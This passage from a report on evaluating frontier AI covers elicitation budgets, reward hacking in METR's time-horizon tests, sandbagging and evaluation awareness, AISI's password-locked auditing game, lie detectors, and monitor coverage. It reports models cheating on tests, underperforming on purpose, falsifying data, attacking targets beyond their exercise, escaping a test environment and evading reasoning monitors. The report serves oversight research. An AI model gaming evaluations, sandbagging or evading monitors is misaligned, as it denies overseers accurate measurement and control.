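| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
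| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (clinical reasoning) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gains on both FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam differed widely between models. On HealthBench, all six models stopped improving within the usual budget, although the new limit was more than 600 times larger. On TerminalBench, all six were still improving at the new limit, and the gain was small partly because the usual budget was already large. Newer models generally scored higher at large budgets, so a small fixed budget can increasingly understate what the latest models can do.

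Generous testing can also overstate what a user would get. McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as a success if any submission was correct, even when the model had no way to identify the correct one. When they counted only the first or last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. Counting any correct submission is appropriate for an attacker who can test each exploit, but not for a patient who must act on one answer.

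Giving a model more effort sometimes does not improve its score. *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a test of organising scattered information, found that GPT-5.6 Terra used 12% more tokens at a higher reasoning setting and scored 1.0 point lower on average, a difference consistent with chance. Combining three runs tripled the cost and changed the score by at most half a point.

Evaluators also have good reason to limit token budgets when comparing models. AISI caps its narrow cyber tasks at 2.5 million tokens because, without the cap, the latest models succeed too often for their limits to be measured. However, scores obtained under the cap do not show that a model cannot do something.

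To support a claim of inability, the evaluator should put in at least as much effort as the people who might misuse the model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy, which promises to scale elicitation to the resources of the relevant attackers. The review gave this part of the policy 75%, noting that it did not specify those resources. A developer can give evaluators advantages that outsiders lack, such as a version of the model without safety training and permission to train it for the dangerous task. Barnett and Thiergart warn that this advantage depends on security, because attackers who steal the model can also remove its safety training and train it for that task. If the concern is a model acting on its own, the evaluator has to get close to the model's true limit, and nobody knows how to show that she has.

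### Scoring errors in both directions

Some recorded failures are mistakes by the evaluator, who may use a wrong answer key, leave out a file the task needs, or count a refusal as inability when the model could have carried out the request. When METR expanded its set of software tasks in January 2026, it also changed or removed tasks, mainly because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring contained errors or models could easily cheat on them (METR, 2026). Evaluators can find many of these problems by having people solve the same tasks and by reading the records of failed runs.

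Scoring can also make a model look more capable than it is. Reward hacking, in which a model gets credit through a shortcut, has a large effect on METR's time horizons, a widely cited measure of AI progress. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that METR predicts the model would complete half the time. To estimate it, METR first uses a small set of practice tasks to choose a harness. It then runs the model six times on each test task, reviews suspicious runs, and fits a curve of success rate against task length.

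GPT-5.4 initially appeared to have a time horizon of about 13 hours. According to OpenAI's playbook, METR's reviewers found that some successes came from reward hacking, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours once METR removed them.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR could not settle on a single figure. In its June 2026 evaluation, METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested on the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR published three estimates:

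| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, although it may never have tried. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR said that none of the three resulting figures was a robust measurement.

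Publishing all three figures was more informative than publishing one, because the choice of scoring rule mattered more than chance variation between runs. A reader who saw only 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40, would reasonably have concluded that 71 hours was very unlikely, but that interval does not include uncertainty about the scoring rule. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the standard figure alone would have made the model seem roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. A reader who saw only the largest figure would have thought the model could do nearly seven weeks of full-time human work. With all three figures, readers could see that the test could not distinguish between these possibilities.

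METR still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, relying on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is reasonable when a test stops giving reliable results, as long as readers know the conclusion no longer depends on the test.

Cheating also distorts comparisons between models. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that on CheatBench, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, the chance of cheating ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok. A change in how evaluators score cheating could therefore alter one model's result much more than another's.

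METR's test also had too few long tasks to measure capable models reliably, and METR considers any estimate above 16 hours on that set unreliable. In November 2026 it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". The update included much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

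### Tools that arrive after the test

The result of a well-run test can become outdated even if the model stays the same. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. On the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, it exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. With a new harness from the Naptime project, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when allowed several attempts.

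Developers also update their models. McFadyen and colleagues report that a later version of Mythos Preview became the first model to complete both of AISI's cyber ranges. A claim about what a model cannot do therefore needs to specify the model version and the test date. Prices also fall, so a token budget that only a large organisation can afford today may later be within an ordinary user's reach.

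*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the AI safety research institute MIRI, found that extra computing during use brings diminishing returns and eventually stops helping. To match a model trained with ten times as much compute, a user would need about 25 times as much computing during use. A developer can set an expiry date for its claim that a model lacks an ability, and retest the model when better tools appear. This works well if the model runs only on the developer's own servers, since the developer can withdraw it after a bad result. A developer cannot take back a model it has published for anyone to download, so its claim has to hold for tools that do not exist yet.

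### What evaluators and developers should disclose

OpenAI's playbook recommends that every evaluation report state what kind of claim the test was designed to support. To estimate what a model can do, the evaluator should use the strongest credible harness, tools and budget. To compare models, she should give them the same tasks, scoring and budget, with a shared harness or a fixed set of harnesses chosen in advance. To test safeguards, she should use the strongest attack that a realistic opponent could mount. The playbook asks for details of:

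- the tasks and the skills or behaviour they test;
- the model, its reasoning setting, tools, harness and safeguards;
- the budget, including tokens, attempts, time and money;
- the methods of elicitation, and how closely the test matches the broader claim;
- the checks for reward hacking, refusals, deliberate underperformance and prior exposure to the answers, and how any confirmed cases affected the score.

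OpenAI recommends describing a score as a lower bound if performance is still improving when the budget runs out. It also asks for the expected cost per success where evaluators can measure it. If an attempt costs $50 and 1 in 20 succeeds, an attacker pays $1,000 per success on average. That price would deter few serious attackers, even though a 5% success rate sounds low.

OpenAI has an interest in how others test its models, and it asks evaluators to run at least a baseline test on Codex, its own agent software. But its main recommendations would generally lead evaluators to find more capability in its models. The playbook does not settle how outsiders should evaluate a model's tendency to misbehave.

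Researchers often omit basic details of how they tested a model. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) reviewed thousands of academic papers that evaluated language models. Only 21.2% of the full papers on reasoning models disclosed whether the reasoning mode was on, and only 18.4% of full papers gave the date of testing. Yet an estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. *Frontier Lag* argues that a capability claim without its elicitation details is only a claim about one test configuration.

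*Declare and Justify*, by Barnett and Thiergart, proposed a stricter rule. Regulators would require developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, and outside experts would review the justifications. For example, a developer would have to justify its assumptions that it had considered every route to harm, that its proxy tasks were valid and that its elicitation was adequate. If it also used today's tests to predict the safety of its next model, it would have to justify further assumptions, such as the assumption that weaker warning signs would appear well before the dangerous ability. Regulators could halt development if the justifications were inadequate.

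The two approaches differ in who bears the burden of proof. Under OpenAI's recommendations, readers receive the details and judge for themselves. Under Barnett and Thiergart's rule, a developer that cannot defend an assumption may not use the test as evidence of safety. Nobody can yet justify some of the assumptions about models acting on their own, so for high-risk systems the rule could amount to a ban until the science improves. A regulator who finds that too severe could still adopt the disclosure requirement and leave out the power to halt development.

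### When a claim of inability is reasonable

Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations cannot set an upper limit on what a model can do, because nobody can show that testers elicited everything it is capable of. This objection is strong against claims that cover every possible user and tool. It can still be reasonable to make a narrower claim, that people with specified resources could not get the model to do a particular task by a given date. The evidence for such a claim is strongest when skilled evaluators used more resources than those people have, a bigger budget had stopped improving results, and the model still fell far short.

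A larger token budget can help to show whether a model failed for lack of ability or lack of tokens. Two of the five models that McFadyen and colleagues examined on The Last Ones stopped improving before the 100-million-token limit. Mythos Preview stopped improving after completing most of the steps, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to have reached the limit of its ability. A shortage of tokens is therefore unlikely to explain Sonnet 4.5's failure, although a different harness might still help.

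The required margin depends on how much the result could change because of better elicitation and measurement errors. Suppose a danger requires a model with a time horizon of 160 hours, about a month of full-time human work. METR estimated the horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model from 2025, at between 75 and 350 minutes. An evaluator could multiply the upper figure by seven, the increase AISI found with larger budgets on cyber tasks, and then by 2.3, the shift calculated in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) for a systematic error in the human completion times. The result is about 94 hours, still below 160. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the same calculation gives about 182 hours even from the lowest of METR's three estimates, so a claim of inability would not be reasonable.

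This calculation is only a rough check, partly because the sevenfold increase comes from a different set of tasks. Equal ratios of task length also do not always mean equal differences in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes, while difficulty rose steadily beyond that. A model that manages 3-minute tasks may therefore be close to managing 30-minute ones, even though they are ten times as long.

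Even failing by a wide margin is convincing evidence of inability only if the model was trying to succeed. A model that deliberately underperforms could fail by just as much, and extra budget would not reveal that it was doing so.

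## Models that recognise tests or underperform on purpose

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test, whether the model chooses to underperform or people trained it to. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. The two often occur together, but a model can recognise a test and still perform as well as it can, and a model trained to fail certain questions may fail them without recognising the test.

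An evaluator who sees a low score has to tell sandbagging apart from more ordinary explanations.

| Reason for the low score | Could the model do the task? | What might raise the score |
|---|---|---|
| Incapacity | No | Teaching the model new skills |
| Refusal | Perhaps, but it openly declines | Testing a version without safety training |
| Weak elicitation | Yes, with more help | Better tools, prompts or a larger budget |
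| Sandbagging | Yes, but it holds back | Removing the reason for holding back, or training the model on correct answers |

Refusals are the easiest form of underperformance to correct for. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September 2026, describes a test of 60 questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge. Astra scored 63%, below the expert baseline of 80%. When OpenAI counted every refusal and guarded answer as a success, the score rose to 90%. OpenAI could not have made this correction if Astra had given plausible wrong answers instead.

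A dishonest developer might train a model to sandbag so that it fools evaluators. An honest developer might cause sandbagging by accident, for example by trying to erase dangerous knowledge with a technique that only hides it. A model might also sandbag because it works out that a high score would interfere with its goals. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* describes GPT-5 sandbagging to keep capabilities it needed for a long-term goal. Apollo Research also found that the goals in the model's instructions strongly influenced its deception, so this sandbagging result doesn't show how often GPT-5 would sandbag in ordinary use.

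Evaluation awareness can also distort tests of how a model tends to behave. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than usual because it expects to be graded, or worse because it believes nothing in the test is real.

### Why more trials do not help

More trials cannot reduce the chance of missing a dangerous capability below the chance that the model recognises the test and deliberately fails every trial. Suppose a model would succeed in 30% of its attempts at a dangerous task if it tried. The chance that 20 honest attempts all fail is only 0.08%. But if there is a 5% chance that the model recognises the test and fails on purpose throughout, the chance of seeing no successes falls only from 5.08% with 20 trials to 5.00% with 299.

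Varying the tasks and their settings is more useful than repeating the same ones, because a model is more likely to recognise a test from features of the task than at random. These features, such as an implausible company name or a suspiciously convenient opportunity to cheat, stay the same when the evaluator repeats the task. If the model instead noticed half of all tests at random, independently each time, an evaluator could compensate by running 598 clean trials instead of 299 to reach an upper limit of 1%.

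### The UK AISI auditing game

To measure how well evaluators detect sandbagging, researchers need models whose hidden abilities they already know. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) built such models at AISI and used them in a contest between two teams, with a referee to enforce the rules. A red team of three or four people prepared five models and chose the tests. A blue team of the same size had to identify which models were sandbagging, and on which tests, without knowing how the red team had trained them.

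Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, were sandbaggers. The red team trained them to imitate a weaker model unless a secret trigger appeared in the input, a technique called password-locking. Each sandbagger had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the trigger on at least one test, which let the researchers confirm the hidden ability. Cedar underperformed on many tests, and Oak only on a set of hacking challenges.

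The other three models, Baobab, Maple and Yew, were benign. The red team gave Baobab and Maple odd habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages, to attract false suspicion. Oak had some of the same habits. Yew was a copy of a small model that the red team had padded to look larger.

The tests covered reasoning, programming, science, hacking and tic-tac-toe. For comparison, the blue team had a weak model that it knew to be benign. In the first phase, the team had 160 person-hours to read the models' outputs, try different prompts and examine their internal activity. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. To win, it had to give each sandbagger at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and each benign model no more than 50%, and support its accusations with clear evidence.

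| Model | Truth | Blue team's probability of sandbagging, phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

In phase one, the blue team caught Oak but missed Cedar, and wrongly flagged all three benign models. It named Cedar as the only model fit for deployment. It suspected Oak most strongly on a reasoning test where Oak was not sandbagging. In phase two, it caught Cedar and cleared Maple, but cleared Oak too and still flagged the other two benign models.

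The blue team therefore detected one of the two sandbaggers in each phase, but it also raised false alarms on all three benign models in the first phase and two of three in the second. These samples are too small to give a useful detection probability: the exact 95% confidence interval for one detection in two attempts is 1.3% to 98.7%. Taylor and colleagues give no estimate. They also suspect that the blue team exaggerated its probabilities because the rules rewarded confidence.

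The blue team read transcripts by hand and with automated tools. It found nothing suspicious in Cedar, whose mistakes looked like those of the weaker model it imitated. An automated reviewer took Baobab's score of almost exactly 50% on a science test as a sign of careful calibration. The team also distrusted Yew for repeating failed commands, although Yew was the trusted comparison model with padding. The team had expected a more capable model, so it took Yew's weakness for pretence. Taylor and colleagues conclude that a sandbagger trained to imitate a weaker model can defeat transcript review.

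The team reached most of its phase-one verdicts by trying different prompts and looking for unexpected jumps in score. Oak improved by 8 points on the hacking challenges, which was a real clue. But benign models often improved as much, even after irrelevant prompts such as Bible verses, and some improved more than Cedar. The team never found a principled way to separate suspicious gains from ordinary ones. Asking the models directly about sandbagging, or trying to trick them into confessing, did not help.

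**Probes.** A probe is a simple classifier that looks for a pattern, such as deception, in a model's internal activity. Probes correctly gave Cedar high deception scores on many tests, but the blue team didn't trust the scores enough to act on them. The double negatives in Baobab and Oak set off false alarms, and the probe for Oak did not work properly. Taylor and colleagues consider probes promising but vulnerable to this kind of interference.

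The most effective method was to train a model on a single correct demonstration of the test task and see whether its score jumped. The training fully restored Cedar's performance. The blue team ran out of time to try it on Oak, but the researchers found after the game that it would have raised Oak's score on the hacking challenges by 35 points. Oak's secret trigger raised the same score by only 13 points, so the size of a jump does not measure how much a model was underperforming on purpose. Benign models sometimes improved too. Baobab, for example, gained 10 points in science.

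Training a model on one test and measuring it on another worked for Cedar but failed for Oak, which sandbagged very narrowly. Training the models not to refuse requests lowered their scores. After the game, the researchers tried adding random noise to the models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. This sometimes raised a sandbagger's score, but it couldn't reliably distinguish sandbagging from weak elicitation.

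Taylor and colleagues conclude from these results that removing sandbagging is easier than detecting it. An evaluator who only needs to measure what models can do may train all of them on correct demonstrations, accepting that some benign models will also improve. She then gets a better estimate of ability without accusing anyone of sandbagging. To investigate whether a model or developer is being deceptive, she still needs a detector, and the game did not produce a reliable one.

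The game may have been harder or easier than detecting sandbagging in practice. The red team trained the sandbagging directly into its models, so they produced no written reasoning about it. A model that had to work out when to underperform might produce such reasoning. But training may recover hidden abilities more easily from password-locked models than from a model that sandbags without having been trained to. Such a model could perform well whenever it detected signs of training and underperform afterwards. For open-ended work such as research, evaluators may also have no correct demonstrations to train the model on.

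### What outside testers concluded about GPT-6 Astra

A test can find no sandbagging and still give reason for doubt. If a model often mentions being tested when it has an incentive to underperform, and never mentions it otherwise, it can tell the two situations apart, even if its scores show no sign that it acted on the difference.

Awareness of being tested became a central problem for the testers of GPT-6 Astra. Apollo had three days to test a near-final version for strategic deception and sabotage in six simulated settings. According to OpenAI's system card, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%) of one research task, compared with 36 of 100 runs for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When the instructions explained the harm that false labels would cause, Astra produced none in 20,000 runs.

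The rule of three puts the upper limit for those 20,000 runs at 0.015%. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in an evaluation in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7% at the former setting. Because of this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment". (Alignment means that a model's goals and behaviour match what its developers intend.)

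AISI faced the opposite difficulty, because Astra did misbehave in AISI's tests. AISI ran the model in simulated cybersecurity exercises with OpenAI's filters against cyber misuse switched off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack on software outside the exercise in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Clearer instructions reduced the problem, but Astra still attacked outside targets twice in one set of 500 runs with a more explicit ban on using the internet.

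Astra often considered whether its environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. AISI could not say how much this affected Astra's actions. If Astra attacked only when it had correctly concluded that the targets were fake, the results would be much weaker evidence of how it would behave in the real world. However, AISI pointed out that other developers' models had attacked real environments after wrongly calling them simulated. AISI concluded that Astra could possibly attempt such attacks outside a simulation, and named simulation awareness as the main limitation of its results.

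AISI also found no sabotage of safety research in a separate test where nobody prompted Astra to attempt it, but warned that its tests covered only a narrow range of bad behaviour. AISI found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but had not tested whether Astra could do so and made no claim about that.

OpenAI presented the evidence more confidently. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, called Astra "better aligned than GPT‑5.6 Sol" and mentioned neither Apollo's conclusion nor evaluation awareness. OpenAI stated in its launch post that Astra went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases on a new test, compared with 48% for Sol without production safeguards. But the system card notes that a zero rate does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real use. On 9 September, OpenAI expanded the card's discussion of such limits.

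The launch-day overview did disclose another serious weakness: Astra could sandbag undetected when told to. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also acknowledged at the launch briefing that "as the models become more capable, understanding exactly what they can do gets harder" (quoted in Bensinger, 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*).

OpenAI also compared Astra with Sol by replaying 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with each model, rather than using staged tests. Its automated monitor flagged 34 serious problems for Astra and 73 for Sol. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of these tasks, against 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This supports the claim that Astra misbehaves less than Sol on that kind of work, unless Astra recognised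 more of the tests than its reasoning showed.

Critics have also overstated the testers' conclusions. Rodriguez (2026) said on a podcast that the testers "couldn’t tell whether Astra was safe". Apollo's published conclusion was only that the low rates of misbehaviour it measured were not substantial evidence in either direction. Apollo did not assess every aspect of Astra's safety.

thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than the earlier GPT-6 Astra.

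### The argument that exact sandbagging is undetectable

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, October 2026) argues that no purely behavioural test, however good, can detect a model that exactly imitates a weaker one. It starts from the premise that an evaluator can judge only the differences she can perceive.

Testing can establish a minimum for what a candidate is able to distinguish, but never a maximum. Suppose an examiner cannot tell two shades of blue apart. A candidate who can tell them apart can answer as though they were identical, and the examiner will never know. But if the candidate confuses red with green, which the examiner sees clearly, he cannot hide this weakness once she tests both colours.

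The general argument depends on several assumptions:

- The evaluator sees only the model's replies and nothing of its internal workings.
- Each reply depends only on the current input, including any random seed, so the model carries no memory from one question to the next.
- The model can draw every distinction that the evaluator can, and it knows how she draws them.
- Every question has at least one reply that the evaluator would accept.
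- The model can produce whatever replies the imitation requires.

In the simplest case, a strong model imitates a weak one exactly, giving every possible reply with the same probability. Any rule based on replies will then raise an alarm equally often for both models, so the detection probability equals the false alarm rate. By Bayes' rule, the test result doesn't change the probability of a violation. If a regulator thought there was a 10% chance that the model was hiding something, she would still think so after a clean result.

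Barnett and Thiergart had already argued that evaluations cannot set an upper limit on a model's ability, because the evaluator may not have elicited everything the model can do. Mahran's argument applies even to an evaluator with unlimited effort and budget. He concludes that anyone who uses behavioural tests alone to show that a model lacks an ability must assume that the model is cooperating.

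This result has limits. A model that imitated a weaker one on every input it ever received would be no more dangerous than the weaker one. To do more harm, it would have to behave differently under some conditions, and an evaluator who recreated those conditions could see the difference. But she may not know the conditions, or may be unable to recreate them convincingly. Imperfect imitation can also leave traces that a more discerning evaluator, or a group of evaluators with different blind spots, would notice. The argument does not cover training, which changes the model, or direct inspection of the model's internals. However, Mahran warns that a probe that fails to separate the relevant internal states cannot prove that an ability is absent.

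His theory does not address whether any real model could compute such an imitation. OpenAI's tests of Astra show some of the necessary skill. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. Sol's accuracy also fell. OpenAI had an automated monitor check the models' written reasoning for signs of sandbagging. When the models were also told to avoid detection, the monitor detected fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate errors but nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging by Astra. These figures show what Astra can do when instructed, and OpenAI did not find that it sandbags on its own initiative.

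### Lie detectors and training that exposes hidden behaviour

An evaluator could also ask a model whether it held back and check the answer for lies. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four lie detectors at AISI. One was a second AI model that read the first model's written reasoning, one used the probabilities the first model assigned to its words, and two were probes of the first model's internal activity.

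The researchers first told 31 models to lie about facts they knew. They then trained 13 models to conceal a behaviour or belief, and checked the models' written reasoning to confirm that they knew what they were denying. This check matters because a model trained to repeat a falsehood may come to believe it, and a lie detector would then be correct not to flag the statement.

The researchers scored each detector by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies it catches and the share of honest answers it clears. Guessing gives 50%. On models told to lie, the three detectors that did not read the models' reasoning had median scores between 81% and 85%. On models trained to lie, two of them fell to 50% and 52%, and the third, a new probe, reached 65%. The detector that read the reasoning reached 82%, but the researchers had selected models whose written reasoning revealed the lie, which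 favoured that detector.

Suppose the best probe is equally accurate on lies and honest answers, so that it catches 65% of lies and wrongly flags 35% of honest answers. If the prior probability of a lie is 10%, a clean result lowers it only to 5.6%. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes, though they may be useful alongside other evidence.

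Cooney and colleagues also show why a detector's published accuracy needs checking. Earlier research had reported that a probe caught at least 96% of lies with a 1% false alarm rate. That figure fell to 73.2% when they corrected a discrepancy in how the released code set the alarm threshold.

Another approach is to convince the model that it is not being monitored. Telling it so rarely works if it suspects a test, because it may treat the statement as part of the test. In *Propensities Please*, Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026) therefore trained models on invented documents that made the statement believable. They then compared how often each model misbehaved when its instructions described monitoring as on or off.

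None of the 13 publicly available models they first examined reliably hid its behaviour from evaluators, so they had to create models that did, mostly by instructing them to pursue a secret goal. In a simple sales task, one such model withheld damaging information from a customer in 11% of unmonitored runs before the training and 90% afterwards. In programming tasks, cheating in unmonitored runs rose from 16% to 58%, while the model never cheated in 100 monitored attempts.

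In another set of programming tasks, the training raised cheating from 39% to 100% when the instructions described monitoring as off, but also from 3% to 32% when they described it as on. An evaluator who saw only the second increase could not tell whether the training had exposed a hidden tendency or created a new one. The training also often damaged the models' reasoning until the researchers added a correction. Some versions of the cover story had little effect, so a model may continue to behave well because the training failed to instil the story. Haroen and colleagues therefore treat a wider gap between monitored and unmonitored behaviour as evidence of concealment, but do not treat the absence of a gap as evidence of honesty.

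### What an evaluator may say after a clean result

If a model knew it was in a test, the evaluator can still report what it did there. She can say that she saw no forbidden actions in a stated number of runs, and how often the model showed signs of awareness. She should not turn the upper limit from those runs into a limit on behaviour in ordinary use, because the model may behave differently when it sees no sign of a test. Using Apollo's figures, a defensible statement would be:

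> The model falsified data in 0.17% of 10,000 runs of one simulated research task. It mentioned being evaluated in about half of samples across our tests at the highest reasoning setting, so we draw no conclusion about how often it would falsify data in real work.

The measured rate of awareness is a minimum, since a model can recognise a test without writing that down. In OpenAI's tests of how well models follow instructions about their own reasoning, Astra succeeded in 60.9% of medium-length samples, compared with 16.1% for Sol. A low rate of stated awareness is therefore less reassuring for Astra, which has more control over what its reasoning shows. Evaluators can also test directly whether a model can tell tests from real use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examined this alongside four models' willingness to sabotage safety research.

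An evaluator can make a stronger claim if her conclusion holds after she tries to correct for test recognition or deliberate underperformance. For a claim about behaviour, she can report the result separately for samples in which the model shows no sign of recognising the test, as OpenAI did with its coding tasks. For a claim about ability, she can train the model on correct demonstrations and test it again on new questions. If it still fails by a wide margin, she may say that neither ordinary testing nor this training revealed the ability. If she concludes that the model lacks the ability, she has to state her assumption that it was not also underperforming on purpose during training.

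## Monitors on running systems: catch rate, false alarms and delay

A monitor checks a model during real work, so it can catch violations that staged tests never trigger. But violations may be a tiny share of what it checks, and it has to catch them early enough for someone to act.

### What a monitor can see

What a monitor can detect depends on whether it reads the model's actions, its network traffic or its written reasoning. A command that deletes a company's files is evidence of misconduct by itself, but OpenAI notes in the GPT-6 Astra system card that actions alone rarely show whether a model underperformed on purpose. The written reasoning may show this if the model states its intention there.

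Network traffic shows where a connection goes, but it often doesn't show why the connection was made. When OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment in July 2026, they reached the internet through an internal server that supplied them with software packages. They had permission to use that server, so a monitor that checked only for direct connections to outside addresses would have flagged nothing.

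An automated monitor typically gives each action a suspicion score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also flags more permitted actions.

### Why "99.9% accurate" misleads

Suppose a company's models take a million actions a day, of which 10 are violations. A monitor with a 90% detection probability and a 0.1% false alarm rate raises about 9 true alarms and 1,000 false ones a day. Fewer than 1 alarm in 100 is a real violation, because only 1 action in 100,000 is a violation to begin with.

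The company could truthfully call this monitor 99.9% accurate, since it classifies about 998,999 of the million actions correctly. A monitor that never raised an alarm would be 99.999% accurate. Accuracy is a poor measure here because almost all the actions are innocent.

The table shows how the same monitor might perform at three thresholds. The rates are illustrative.

| Threshold | Detection probability | False alarm rate | True alarms a day | False alarms a day |
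|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 0.01% | 6 | 100 |
| Middle | 90% | 0.1% | 9 | 1,000 |
| Low | 99% | 1% | 9.9 | 10,000 |

If a reviewer needs ten minutes for each alarm, the middle threshold creates about 168 hours of work a day, enough for 21 people on eight-hour shifts. Developers therefore add a second stage that filters the alarms before a person sees them. If that stage keeps 90% of the true alarms and 2% of the false ones, reviewers receive about 28 alarms a day, 8 of them true. The filter also lowers the whole system's detection probability from 90% to 81%. A developer that publishes only the first stage's catch rate therefore overstates how much its reviewers will see.

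Anthropic uses a pipeline of this kind. According to the blog rud.is (2026), which went through the company's August 2026 risk report, a second stage removes false positives and passes about 50 records of model activity a week to researchers for manual review.

### How much of the traffic the monitor reads

The detection probability also depends on coverage, the share of activity that the monitor reads. According to rud.is, Anthropic's coverage varies greatly by type of traffic.

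| Traffic | What the monitor reads | Share read |
|---|---|---|
| Extended reasoning from common agent software | Model's output | All |
| Extended reasoning with signs of tool use | Model's output | 5% |
| Impactful tool calls from common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

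If a monitor catches 90% of the violations it reads but reads only 25% of the traffic, it catches 22.5% of single-step violations. It has more chances to catch longer violations. If a violation takes 20 tool calls and the monitor samples each call independently, it has a 99.7% chance of reading at least one at 25% coverage, but only a 4% chance at 0.2%. A call it does read may still look harmless without the others.

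Gaps in a monitor's coverage can last for months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that classifiers meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats between May 2025 and April 2026. The filters' detection probability was zero for those chats, however well they worked elsewhere.

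OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's tool use, inside the company and by customers. Its coverage was narrower before the summer. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, the company had monitored written reasoning mainly in employees' coding work rather than in research workloads. The agents that broke out were running in a research environment. Anyone claiming full coverage should therefore name the activity covered.

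### Estimating the miss rate with planted cases

A developer knows which violations its monitor caught but not how many it missed. It can test the monitor by planting violations of its own. If the monitor flags 45 of 50 planted violations, the estimated detection probability is 90%, with an exact 95% confidence interval of 78% to 97%.

The estimate holds only for the kinds of misbehavior that were planted. OpenAI's tests of Astra show how much the kind matters. OpenAI instructed Astra to misbehave in various ways, then removed the instruction from the record before the monitor read it.

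| Planted behaviour | Monitor | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking a decoy target, with no mention of monitoring | Reads reasoning only | 100% |
| Attacking the same decoy | Reads reasoning and actions | 100% |
| Secretly solving a hard maths problem during coding work | Reads reasoning and actions, told to look for this | 100% |
| Deliberately failing coding tasks | First stage of OpenAI's production monitor | Below 50% |
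| Deliberately failing coding tasks and hiding it | First stage of OpenAI's production monitor | 2.1% |
| Deliberately failing questions on dangerous knowledge | First stage of OpenAI's production monitor | Close to 0% |

An average of these rows would be meaningless because it would depend on how many cases of each kind OpenAI chose to plant. The results also come from a model that was following instructions, and a model that misbehaved without being told to might leave different traces.

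A catch rate also depends on what counts as caught. In another test, OpenAI told Astra to sabotage reconstructions of the company's own services, for example by disabling monitoring. A specialised monitor that read the full record missed almost nothing, but the production system sometimes failed to give the sabotage the top priority needed to page the security team. OpenAI could count such a case as caught, because the system may still have flagged it at a lower priority, or as missed, because it did not page the team.

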